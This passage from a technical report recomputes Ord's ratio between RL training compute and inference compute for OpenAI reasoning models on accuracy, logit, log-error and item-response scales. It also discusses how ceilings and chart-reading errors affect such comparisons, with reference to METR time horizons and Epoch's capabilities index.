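The Hex agents learned by RL, so their slope ratio can be compared with the one Ord estimated for o1. Ten times more training compute had the same effect as 1.18 orders of magnitude more search, which makes the ratio 0.85. An order of magnitude of RL training was therefore slightly more effective than one of search in Hex, whereas Ord found it to be about half as effective for o1. The comparison is imperfect because Jones's training compute went into larger networks as well as longer training, while o1's RL line presumably describes a model of fixed size. Still, the result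 shows that a ratio of 2 isn't a general property of RL.

### Fewer tokens for the same score

Ord's second line of evidence takes the same form and uses OpenAI's published charts of accuracy against inference compute for successive models, each run at several reasoning-effort settings. Ord measured the horizontal distance between the curves and found that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score on AIME. On GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5.

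OpenAI's (2025) announcement of o3 and o4-mini gives some support for the training side of the first comparison. The company wrote that it had scaled both RL training compute and reasoning at inference by a further order of magnitude. If o3 used 10 times as much RL compute as o1 and needs a third of the tokens for the same score, one order of magnitude of RL compute is worth 0.48 orders of magnitude of inference compute, and the ratio of the inference slope to the RL slope is 2.1. Converting the scores to logits or any other scale would not change this ratio.

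The next table shows how the ratio depends on the token saving. The last column assumes that the same exchange rate holds over a much wider range of compute.

| Saving in inference from 10 times more RL compute | Slope ratio | RL compute worth 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 4,400,000 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 16,000 times |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 730 times |
| 15 times (Jones's Hex agents) | 0.85 | 50 times |

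RL and inference would be equally effective if the saving were tenfold, but Ord measured a saving far from that. The evidence therefore supports the claim that RL compute improves performance less than inference compute does, and the test's ceiling can't explain the difference. It supports the figure of 10,000 much less strongly, because a small change in the saving greatly changes the last column. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 outperformed o3 with 50 to 80 percent fewer output tokens on various kinds of task, a saving of between 2 and 5 times. If GPT-5 had 10 times as much RL compute as o3, that range alone covers the first three rows of the table.

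Compute savings are hard to measure where the accuracy curve is flat. Dividing the error in a score by the curve's slope gives the error in the compute estimate, in orders of magnitude. Where accuracy rises by 30 points per order of magnitude of compute, a 2-point error changes the estimate by about 17 percent. Where it rises by only 5 points, the same error changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5, so a true threefold saving could be measured as anything from 1.2-fold to 7.5-fold. Transforming the scores doesn't help, because it stretches the error and the slope together.

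According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), raising the reasoning effort above "low" adds little to scores on simple searches through long documents, but helps considerably with questions about scientific charts. At high effort on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 scored 85.7 percent and o3 scored 83.3 percent. An equal-score comparison cannot include GPT-5's results above o3's best score.

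The same announcement shows why compute should be compared at equal scores. At high effort on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 used 22 percent fewer tokens than o3, a reduction by a factor of 1.3, but it also scored higher, at 74.9 percent against 69.1. This is compatible with Ord's threefold reduction, since GPT-5 could match o3's score at a lower effort setting. However, only GPT-5 had a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, which had not helped o3. GPT-5 also made 45 percent fewer calls to outside tools, and a count of output tokens leaves out the computation those tools use.

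It is also somewhat unclear whether the o1 and o3 chart measures tokens or cost. Ord describes the horizontal axis as tokens but calls o3's trend "about 3x cheaper", and OpenAI headed its charts of the two models "Cost vs performance". The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time that o3 cost somewhat less per token than o1, which cost $60 per million output tokens. If the axis shows cost, part of o3's saving comes from its lower price per token. If that price were two-thirds of o1's, for example, a threefold saving in cost would be a twofold saving in tokens, and the slope ratio would rise from 2.1 to 3.3.

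In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score, nearly nine times fewer, but the cost had fallen only about threefold because each token was more expensive. Neither token count nor cost measures compute exactly, since a larger model does more computation per token and prices also depend on hardware and profit margins.

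Successive models differ in more than RL compute. Developers can train a model to reason more concisely, as Epoch AI says Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and they can improve the training method. If a better method made each unit of o3's RL compute do as much as three of o1's, the effective increase was 30 times, not 10, and the slope ratio for a fixed method would be 3.1. But o3 also learned to use tools through RL, so some of its extra training may have gone into skills that AIME does not test. If so, the ratio for mathematics alone would be lower. It is unclear which effect is larger.

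The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 has a more basic problem, because OpenAI has not published how much RL compute increased between them. Ord wrote that the threefold saving would fit a further tenfold increase, but an increase inferred from the saving cannot be used to confirm the exchange rate. The slope ratio would be 1 if GPT-5 had only three times as much RL compute as o3, and 4.2 if it had 100 times as much. Of the two comparisons, only the one between o1 and o3 is evidence for the exchange rate.

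### Shift and slope

Ord linked RL's poor scaling to how little information the model gets from it. Next-token prediction gives the model something to learn from at every token, while RL may give only a single right-or-wrong signal after a long answer. Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute. A reader pointed out in the essay's online discussion that a constant disadvantage can't explain a shallow slope.

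Suppose an efficient method's accuracy is F(log C), and an inefficient one needs k times as much compute for every score. The inefficient method's accuracy with compute C is then

F(log(C/k)) = F(log C - log k)

If one method needs k times as much compute as another to reach every score, its curve on a logarithmic compute axis is the other's moved to the right by log k. If k is 10,000, the curve moves by four orders of magnitude. When the efficient method goes from 20 to 80 percent between 1 and 100 units of compute, the inefficient one does so between 10,000 and 1,000,000 units. Both methods need a 100-fold increase in compute for that gain, so the slopes are equal.

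The shift still matters a great deal to anyone paying for the compute, because the second method needs 10,000 times as much to reach the same score. But Ord's exchange rate concerns multiples of compute, and a constant shift leaves those unchanged. Ord replied that he meant the connection qualitatively and agreed that the explanation didn't have quite the right form.

Hilton and colleagues produced something close to a pure shift in their digit-labelling task. Each label earned an immediate reward, but the researchers made the training algorithm spread the credit over earlier labels, as if rewards arrived late. They varied how far back the credit reached, called the horizon, from 1 step to 256. The amount of training needed to reach 99 percent accuracy was roughly a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Once the horizon is long, doubling it should therefore roughly double the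 compute without changing the scaling exponent. In the experiment, the line relating the best model size to compute moved to the right but also became somewhat shallower. The researchers attribute the shallower slope to too little training of the larger models.

A slope changes only if the disadvantage grows or shrinks as training continues. The reader suggested three ways it might grow for RL. One is that the information in each right-or-wrong signal falls as accuracy rises, from 1 bit when a model succeeds half the time to 0.47 bits at 90 percent and 0.08 at 99 percent. Developers can reduce this effect by choosing harder problems as the model improves. Another is that a model may adapt too closely to its training problems, which better data would reduce.

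The third possibility is that answers get longer during training, which is where the possible factor of two for DeepSeek's R1 comes from. More generally, if answer length grows as the number of training steps to the power m, total compute grows as the number of steps to the power m + 1. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is 1/(m + 1) of what it would be if answer length stayed constant. For R1, m is roughly 1.

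The reader thought these effects were real but smaller than Ord's estimate implied. Ord's figures imply that RL compute must grow by 3 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training compute for the same gain, while the reader guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many. Matching 100 times more pre-training compute would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute instead of 1,000,000.

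## Scales designed to have no ceiling

There is often no test that can compare models released years apart at equal scores, because the older model fails almost everything on a new test and the newer one solves almost everything on an old one. Several research groups have therefore tried to place models on a scale that many tests share and that has no built-in maximum. The units of such a scale can still be arbitrary.

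### Ability and difficulty

Most of these scales come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty z. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ - z), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x))

The function σ is the inverse of the logit, so the logit of p is θ - z. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73 percent if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88 percent if it is two units above.

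Some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others do, so a common extension adds a discrimination parameter d for each question, which gives p = σ(d·(θ - z)). One extra unit of ability raises the chance of success from 50 to 88 percent when d = 2, but only from 50 to 62 percent when d = 0.5.

Testers estimate all these numbers together from a table of answers. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. The answers therefore don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Both are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius, and neither affects the ratio of two slopes.

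The choice of curve shape matters more. If A = e^θ and B = e^z, the simplest formula becomes p = A/(A+B). The predictions stay the same, but adding a fixed amount to θ now means multiplying A by a fixed factor. We can't tell from the answers whether θ or A is the true measure of ability. The units of θ are equal only because the formula assumes a logistic curve, the same assumption behind the logit.

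### Joining 38 tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole tests instead of single questions. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C - D))

where C is a model's capability, D is a test's difficulty and α is the test's slope, which depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty.

Scores from models that took more than one test put those tests on a common scale. Suppose that α is 1 for two tests and that one model scores 88 percent on the easier test and 27 percent on the harder one. Its capability is then 2 units above the first test's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the tests are 3 units apart. A second model scores 73 percent on the harder test, which puts it 1 unit above that test and 2 units above the first model. It never took the easier test, but the formula predicts it would score 98 percent there.

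Real scores never agree this neatly, so the researchers looked for the values that best fit all of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and left out any model with three or fewer scores. To set the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

GPT-4 scored 1.60, o1 2.28, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and randomly dropping tests kept the estimate mostly between 0.43 and 0.64. Capability also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Across three families of Llama models, the average slope was 0.39 units per order of magnitude. The families ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 and had only four models each, so the slopes are imprecise even on a scale with no ceiling.

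Ho and colleagues also tried relating capability to score with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 percent, instead of a sigmoid. The straight line explained 86.8 percent of the variation, compared with 86.4 percent for the sigmoid, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation. But they imply quite different gains in capability. On a single test, the gain from 80 to 95 percent is 56 percent as large as the gain from 20 to 80 under the sigmoid, but only 25 percent as large under the straight line.

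Using many tests reduces this problem, because a model near the top of one test's range is often in the middle of another's. But few models score well on the hardest tests, so there is little useful data on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, where most models are still on the flat bottom of the curve.

With only one test, the formula rearranges to C = D + logit(score)/α. D drops out of any slope on that test, and α cancels in the ratio of two slopes, so the ratio is the same as in logits. An index of this kind can therefore improve on the logit for comparing RL and inference compute only if there are results for both on several tests, and the o1 charts show only AIME.

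Epoch AI now publishes an updated version of the scale as its Epoch Capabilities Index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two tests have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model has to gain about 13 points on the index for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML.

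The index still needs tests that models have not saturated. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, and it treats any score above 99.9 percent as 99.9. If new models saturated every test, the index could rank them above the others but could hardly measure by how much.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this kind of problem by giving each model four ability scores. The problem matters more with RL, because training on mathematics could raise one ability much more than the others. The measured slope would then depend on how many mathematics tests the index contains.

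Some evidence suggests that scaling slopes are steadier when measured in underlying ability than in raw scores. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently performance rises with model size across tests, developers and types of model, using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The slope had a reliability of 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for general ability, where 1 means complete consistency. But the researchers also found that answers to different questions stayed correlated even after they accounted for ability. Item response theory assumes no such correlation, so its estimates can look more precise than they are.

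### Scaling laws from single questions

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, went back to single questions and made ability a function of compute:

θ = a·ln(compute) + b

They then predicted a test score by averaging σ(d·(θ - z)) over the questions. This accounts for the spread in the questions' difficulty, which the whole-test formula represents with a single slope.

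For pre-training, the researchers used 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten tests and 6,612 snapshots of small language models, which had 4 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 mixtures of text. They used the models trained on five of the mixtures to estimate how difficult each question was. For the other 20 mixtures, they estimated each snapshot's ability from only 50 questions per test, fitted the law to smaller models, and predicted which mixtures would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model.

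They also replaced right-or-wrong scores with the probability a model gave the correct choice, which carries more information. In a simulation, probabilities from two test-takers were enough to recover the questions' difficulties almost perfectly, whereas right-or-wrong scores required at least 64 test-takers. The simulated probabilities had very little noise, so the advantage in practice is probably smaller.

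The results varied by test:

| Tests | Result of the new method |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than the usual scaling laws |
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU | About as good as the best usual method |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No predictive trend |

Truong and colleagues blame the three failures on questions that are too alike. The standard deviation of question difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because questions of equal difficulty are very informative about models close to that level. They are uninformative when the models are far from that level or are mostly guessing, which is plausible for models this small. WinoGrande also anchors the Rosetta Stone scale, though changing that anchor made little difference to the results.

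The evidence on inference compute is thinner. The researchers gave 12 models up to 2,500 attempts at each of 120 questions from four tests. They used 50 attempts per question to estimate the chance of success on a single attempt from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. From that, they calculated the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For nearly every combination of model and test, this predicted the full curve of success against number of attempts better than the raw success rates did. Abilities estimated from the 2024 AIME also predicted the curve for the 2025 exam well.

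They had first removed the questions that models almost never solved. With many attempts, those questions determine how quickly the remaining failures disappear, so the forecasts leave out the hardest part of the curve. In this framework, more attempts also leave θ unchanged and affect results only through k. The framework therefore gives a slope in ability for training compute but none for repeated attempts.

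### Elo ratings and time horizons

Elo ratings, which Jones used for Hex, follow the same A/(A+B) formula, with an opponent in place of a question. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, the ratings are logarithms of a "strength" γ, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ₁/(γ₁+γ₂). The formula sets no maximum rating, but the game may impose one. In Hex, for example, no rating can exceed that of perfect play.

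METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, independently of the models' answers. In the method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's probability of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

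Hours have a meaning that units of θ lack, and task length has no upper limit. But the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal ratios of human time can also represent unequal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A horizon trend that passes through the flat region would make the underlying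 improvement look faster than it was.

A shortage of long tasks has brought back the ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger collection "nearly saturated". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and affected older models less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

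METR responded on November 20 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The top of the scale now depends partly on estimates of how long people would take, because the longest tasks have no measured human times.

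Errors of that kind affect the level of the horizons more than their trend. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, so is every horizon, which shifts the line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested. An untested possibility is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make the error grow with task length and could change the slope.

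### Gaps that have to close

The choice between a bounded and an unbounded scale can determine a conclusion before anyone collects data. Fogelson and colleagues prove this for two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. Let P(C) be performance with compute C, and suppose that P never falls as C grows and has an upper limit. After t years, the slower developer has compute C₀·a^t and the faster one has C₀·b^t, with b > a > 1. Both amounts grow without limit, so the two developers' performance approaches the same value and the gap between them shrinks to zero.

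An unbounded scale allows a lasting gap but doesn't guarantee one. If P = ln C, the gap is t·ln(b/a), which grows every year. If P = ln(ln C), the gap stays constant at ln(ln b/ln a). Fogelson and colleagues show that, for an unbounded scale with reasonably regular growth, the gap vanishes if and only if P grows more slowly than ln(ln C).

The main example is the number of nines of reliability, which is the log-error scale in base 10. An accuracy of 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three.

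In the next table, both developers start at 80 percent accuracy, and their effective compute grows at the rates the researchers estimated. Better hardware and algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by about 3.8 a year, and rising budgets multiply the leader's by a further 3. As before, halving the error rate takes 90 times more compute.

| Year | Slower developer | Faster developer | Gap in points | Gap in nines |
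|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.00% | 80.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 92.86% | 96.94% | 4.08 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 97.45% | 99.53% | 2.08 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 99.68% | 99.99% | 0.31 | 1.47 |

The gap between the two developers keeps growing when measured in nines, even though it opens and then closes when measured in percentage points. By year 20, the slower developer's model makes about 30 times as many errors as the other's. That difference matters a great deal to someone who runs thousands of steps unsupervised, but hardly at all to someone who checks every answer.

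Time horizons can also grow without limit, even though error rates cannot fall below zero. If each step of a task has an independent error rate ε, as each token does in the Gompertz derivation, the longest task a model finishes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Halving ε therefore doubles the horizon.

The theorem assumes that both developers are on the same curve. If one has a training method with a higher asymptote, as in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the gap can persist even when measured in percent. The theorem also does not establish how soon a gap closes. In the table, the gap keeps widening for more than three years, which is a long time in this field.

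### Order without distances

Education researchers have argued about such scales for much longer. They object that a test score shows who did better but not by how much, so a conclusion about gaps or trends is safe only if it holds under every reasonable monotone transform of the scores.

Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, re-examined the well-known finding that the gap in reading scores between Black and white children grows from the start of kindergarten to the end of third grade. The gap appeared to grow in two large American surveys. Bond and Lang re-expressed the scores in ways that kept every child's rank, and found that plausible transforms reversed the growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. They concluded that all of the growth up to first grade, and a substantial part of it from first to third grade, probably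 came from decisions about the scale.

Percentages above a cut-off have a similar weakness. In *The problem with “proficiency”* (2008), the education researcher Andrew Ho criticised their use under No Child Left Behind, a US law that judged schools by the share of pupils who counted as proficient. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0.5 and -0.5. If both groups improve by 0.5, the distance between their averages stays at 1.

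| Cut-off | Proficient before | Gap before | Proficient after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 93.3% and 69.1% | 24.2 points | 97.7% and 84.1% | 13.6 points |
| 1 | 30.9% and 6.7% | 24.2 points | 50.0% and 15.9% | 34.1 points |

The gap nearly halves with the low cut-off and grows by two-fifths with the high one. AIME accuracy works in much the same way, except that it counts the questions a model can solve instead of the pupils above a cut-off. As two models improve, their scores converge on an easy exam and can diverge on a hard one.

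The objection also applies to open-ended scales. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was 0.68 units and the gain from o1 to GPT-5 was 0.37, about half as much. Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting capability, C, to a time horizon of exp(3.69·C - 4.58) minutes. The three models' time horizons are then about 4, 46 and 181 minutes, so the first gain is 42 minutes and the second is 135. The models rank in the same order on both scales, but the gains shrink on the Rosetta Stone scale and grow when measured in minutes.

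The same doubt applies to a more striking result from Ho and colleagues, who found that the best models' rate of improvement almost doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That conclusion depends on a unit at the top of the scale being equal to a unit lower down. It is also statistically weak, since their method reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. The doubt about units does not affect comparisons of compute at equal scores, which use only the order of the scores.

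### Tying a scale to something outside it

Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. This expresses gaps in years of schooling, a unit from outside the test. After they corrected for measurement error, the Black-White gap was large and roughly constant across the grades, whereas the uncorrected gap grew rapidly in the early years.

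The best defence of a particular scale is to show that equal steps on it predict equal steps in something people have independent reasons to measure, which gives its distances meaning. Ho and colleagues ran a test of this sort by fitting a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon for about 60 percent of the models, then checking it on the others. Capability explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with 75 percent for the logit of the GPQA Diamond score and a median of 62 percent for the 18 single tests with enough data.

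The result supports combining tests, but it is weaker evidence for the scale's units. Time horizons also come from tests, and Fithian's flat region shows that their steps are unequal. A correlation can also stay high when a scale is stretched a fair amount, so the result doesn't rule out other scales that would give different slopes.

Revenue would be a more independent measure, and Fogelson and colleagues call for more research on how AI revenue grows with compute. But revenue also depends on prices and competition, and a scale that predicts revenue well might predict reliability badly. An outside measure can justify a scale for one purpose but not necessarily for another. A developer who wants fewer errors may have good reason to use a different scale than a developer who wants to sell models that can do longer tasks.

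## The RL-versus-inference ratio recomputed on each scale

Ord calculated the slope ratio in percentage points and rounded it to 2. The other ratios below were calculated for this report from Ord's readings of OpenAI's charts. Those readings are already rounded, so the second digit of any ratio is uncertain.

### The o1 charts

The method is the same on every scale. Convert the scores at the two ends of a line, subtract one from the other, and divide by the orders of magnitude of compute between them. In logits, the inference line (20 to 80 percent) and the RL line (33 to 66 percent) give:

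inference slope = (1.386 - (-1.386))/2 = 1.386

RL slope = (0.663 - (-0.708))/2 = 0.686

slope ratio = 1.386/0.686 = 2.02

Ten times more inference compute therefore matches 2.02 orders of magnitude more RL compute, and 100 times more inference compute matches 10^(2 × 2.02), or about 11,000, times more RL compute.

| Scale | Inference slope | RL slope | Ratio | RL compute worth 100 times more inference |
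|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 16.5 | 1.82 | 4,300 times |
| Probit | 0.842 | 0.426 | 1.97 | 8,900 times |
| Log accuracy | 0.693 | 0.347 | 2.00 | 10,000 times |
| Log accuracy with a second logarithm | 0.988 | 0.491 | 2.01 | 11,000 times |
| Logit | 1.386 | 0.686 | 2.02 | 11,000 times |
| Log-error | 0.693 | 0.339 | 2.04 | 12,000 times |

The ratio hardly changes across scales. On the inference line, the odds of a correct answer rise fourfold per order of magnitude. On the RL line, accuracy rises from about one-third to about two-thirds over two orders of magnitude, so the odds rise from about 1:2 to 2:1, or twofold per order of magnitude. A fourfold rise is two doublings, so the inference line is twice as steep as the RL line in log-odds.

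Both ranges are also centred near 50 percent. The log-error scale shrinks gains below the middle and stretches gains above it, while log accuracy does the opposite. Over a range centred on 50 percent, these effects cancel and the gain on either scale is exactly half the gain in logits, so both slopes halve and their ratio doesn't change. The ratio rises slightly, from 1.8 in points to 2.0 on the other scales, because the inference line covers a wider range. It extends closer to 0 and 100 percent, so the logit stretches it about 11 percent more than the RL line.

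Ord's 10,000 was a generous rounding of the percent-correct ratio of 4,300, but on the other scales the ratio is already close to 10,000. If percent-correct distorted this comparison, it slightly favoured RL.

We can also compare the two lines over the range they share, from 33 to 66 percent. RL needs two orders of magnitude more compute to cover it. Inference needs 33/30 = 1.1 orders (12.6 times more compute) if its line is straight in percent, and 0.99 (9.8 times) if it is straight in logits. The ratios are again 1.82 and 2.02. A comparison at equal scores shouldn't depend on the scale, but this one does because Ord gives the inference scores only at 20 and 80 percent, so we have to assume the line's shape between them. The two versions of the line never differ by more than 1.7 points of accuracy, which is too little to see on the chart.

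A small error in reading the chart affects the result here more than the choice of scale does. If the RL line ends at 63 or 69 percent instead of 66, the ratio in logits becomes 2.24 or 1.84, and the matching increase in RL compute becomes 30,000-fold or 4,700-fold. An error of 3 points either way, which is less than one AIME question, therefore produces a sixfold spread, while changing the scale moved the answer less than threefold.

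### The o3 chart

In the chart from the o3 launch, accuracy rises from 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. The upper figure is far enough from 50 percent that the choice of scale matters. The next table compares this RL line with the same o1 inference line, and its last column gives the accuracy that each scale implies halfway along the RL line.

| Scale | RL slope | Ratio | RL compute worth 100 times more inference | Accuracy halfway |
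|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log accuracy | 0.305 | 2.27 | 35,000 times | 48% |
| Percentage points | 15.5 | 1.94 | 7,400 times | 57% |
| Probit | 0.455 | 1.85 | 5,000 times | 60% |
| Logit | 0.760 | 1.83 | 4,500 times | 62% |
| Log accuracy with a second logarithm | 0.589 | 1.68 | 2,300 times | 66% |
| Log-error | 0.455 | 1.52 | 1,100 times | 70% |

RL does best on the log-error scale, because that scale gives more weight to gains at high accuracy, such as RL's climb to 88 percent. RL cut errors from 74 to 12 percent, a factor of 6.2, whereas inference cut them from 80 to 20 percent, a factor of 4. Those gains carry very little weight on the log-accuracy scale, where RL multiplied the success rate by 3.4 over four orders of magnitude of compute and inference multiplied it by 4 over two.

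The charts fit poorly with the scales at either end of the table, log-error and log accuracy. If log-error were the right scale, the o3 line would pass through 70 percent at its halfway point, 13 points above a straight line in percent. The o1 inference line would pass through 60 percent at its halfway point instead of 50, or through 40 under log accuracy. Gaps of 10 points should be visible even with a handful of dots, and Ord describes the dots on the o1 charts as lying on a relatively straight line. The charts don't show which of percent, logits or probits is the right scale, so the better-supported range from the o3 chart is roughly 4,500 to 7,400 times.

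Whether returns to RL appear to shrink also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the slope is slightly shallower on the o3 chart than on the o1 chart (15.5 against 16.5), but in logits it is about 11 percent steeper. A reader of the raw percentages might conclude that returns to RL had begun to shrink, but the shallower slope could simply be the result of scores approaching the exam's maximum.

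### Two models and another exam

The o3 chart is a weaker basis for the ratio than its four orders of magnitude suggest, because its version of AIME may give different slopes from the other exam for the same progress. If it made every logit slope 10 percent steeper, correcting for this would raise the ratio from 1.8 to 2.0 and the matching RL compute from about 4,500 times to about 10,000 times.

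The RL line also joins two models, and only its last order of magnitude comes from o3. If the combined line is straight in percent, o1 finishes at 72.5 percent, and the slope in logits is 0.67 per order of magnitude for o1 and 1.02 for o3. Against the same inference line, those slopes give ratios of 2.1 for o1 and 1.4 for o3, which correspond to RL compute increases of 13,000 times and 500 times. If the steeper final stretch is real, a better training method could explain it as easily as extra compute could, and a single ratio for the whole chart averages over the change.

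The chart's width is also uncertain because, as Epoch AI noted, the presenters did not explain its horizontal axis. Every ratio is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude the line is assumed to cover. If it covered 3.5 instead of 4, the ratio in logits would drop to 1.6 and the matching increase in RL compute would drop to about 1,600-fold.

### Ceilings and misread scores

Near the top of a scale, small errors in the score have large effects. The table shows how much RL compute would match the effect of 100 times more inference if the final o3 score were 3 points higher or lower than Ord's reading.

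| Scale | 85% | 88% (Ord's reading) | 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12,000 times | 7,400 times | 4,900 times |
| Logit | 9,700 times | 4,500 times | 2,000 times |
| Log-error | 3,000 times | 1,100 times | 430 times |

A 3-point misreading in either direction changes the ratio by a factor of about 2.4 when it is computed in points, 5 in logits and 7 on the log-error scale. The scales that correct best for the ceiling are therefore also the most sensitive to misreadings.

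The ordinary logit puts the ceiling at 100 percent. With a lower ceiling c, the logit becomes ln(p/(c-p)), which makes score gains close to c larger on the logit scale.

| Ceiling for inference | Ceiling for RL | Ratio from the o3 chart | RL compute worth 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.83 | 4,500 times |
| 95% | 95% | 1.71 | 2,600 times |
| 90% | 90% | 1.42 | 700 times |
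| 90% | 100% | 2.19 | 24,000 times |
| 100% | 90% | 1.18 | 230 times |

With a ceiling of 90 percent, o3's final score is only 2 points below the ceiling, which makes RL's measured gain very large. Lowering the ceiling has the opposite effect on the o1 charts, where the inference line ends nearer the ceiling than the RL line does. The ratio there rises from 2.02 to 2.06 with a 95 percent ceiling and to 2.14 with a 90 percent ceiling.

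A shared ceiling of 90 or 95 percent would have to come from faulty questions or answers in the test. That is hard to believe of AIME now that later models have scored 99 percent on it. The last two rows are more worrying, because each curve could level off at its own asymptote and the charts don't show where. The result differs by a factor of 100 between those two rows, even though the data and the transform are the same.

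### From the ratio to the million

Ord's millionfold figure depends on the same ratio. It is the factor by which RL compute must grow to match a 1,000-fold increase in inference, which is the cube of the factor needed to match a tenfold increase. Ord's ratio of 2 gives 100 cubed, or one million. The logit ratio from the o3 chart gives 67 cubed, or about 300,000.

| Scale | From the o1 charts | From the o3 chart |
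|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 280,000 times | 640,000 times |
| Logit | 1.2 million times | 300,000 times |
| Log-error | 1.4 million times | 37,000 times |
| Log accuracy | 1 million times | 6.6 million times |

Cubing the ratio turns its modest differences across scales into a range from 37,000 to 6.6 million. Percent and logits, the scales that best fit the straight-looking charts, give about 300,000 to 1.2 million. Ord's figure falls within that narrower range, near the top.

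The exchange rate between pre-training and inference adds more uncertainty than the choice of scale. With the logit ratio of 1.83, the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for that rate give 4,500 and 20 million, and Jones's rate for Hex gives 20,000.

Even the low figures are large. According to the chart Ord relies on, Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, so multiplying its RL compute by 37,000 would multiply its total training compute by more than 18,000.

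### More attempts at each question

Inference compute can also be used for repeated attempts. OpenAI reported scores for o1 with 64 and 1,000 attempts, and dividing the slopes from those scores by the RL slope from the o1 chart gives very different ratios.

| Use of inference compute | Range | Points | Logit | Log-error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference chart | 20% to 80% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
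| Consensus of 64 attempts | 74% to 83% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Best of 1,000 ranked attempts | 74% to 93% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

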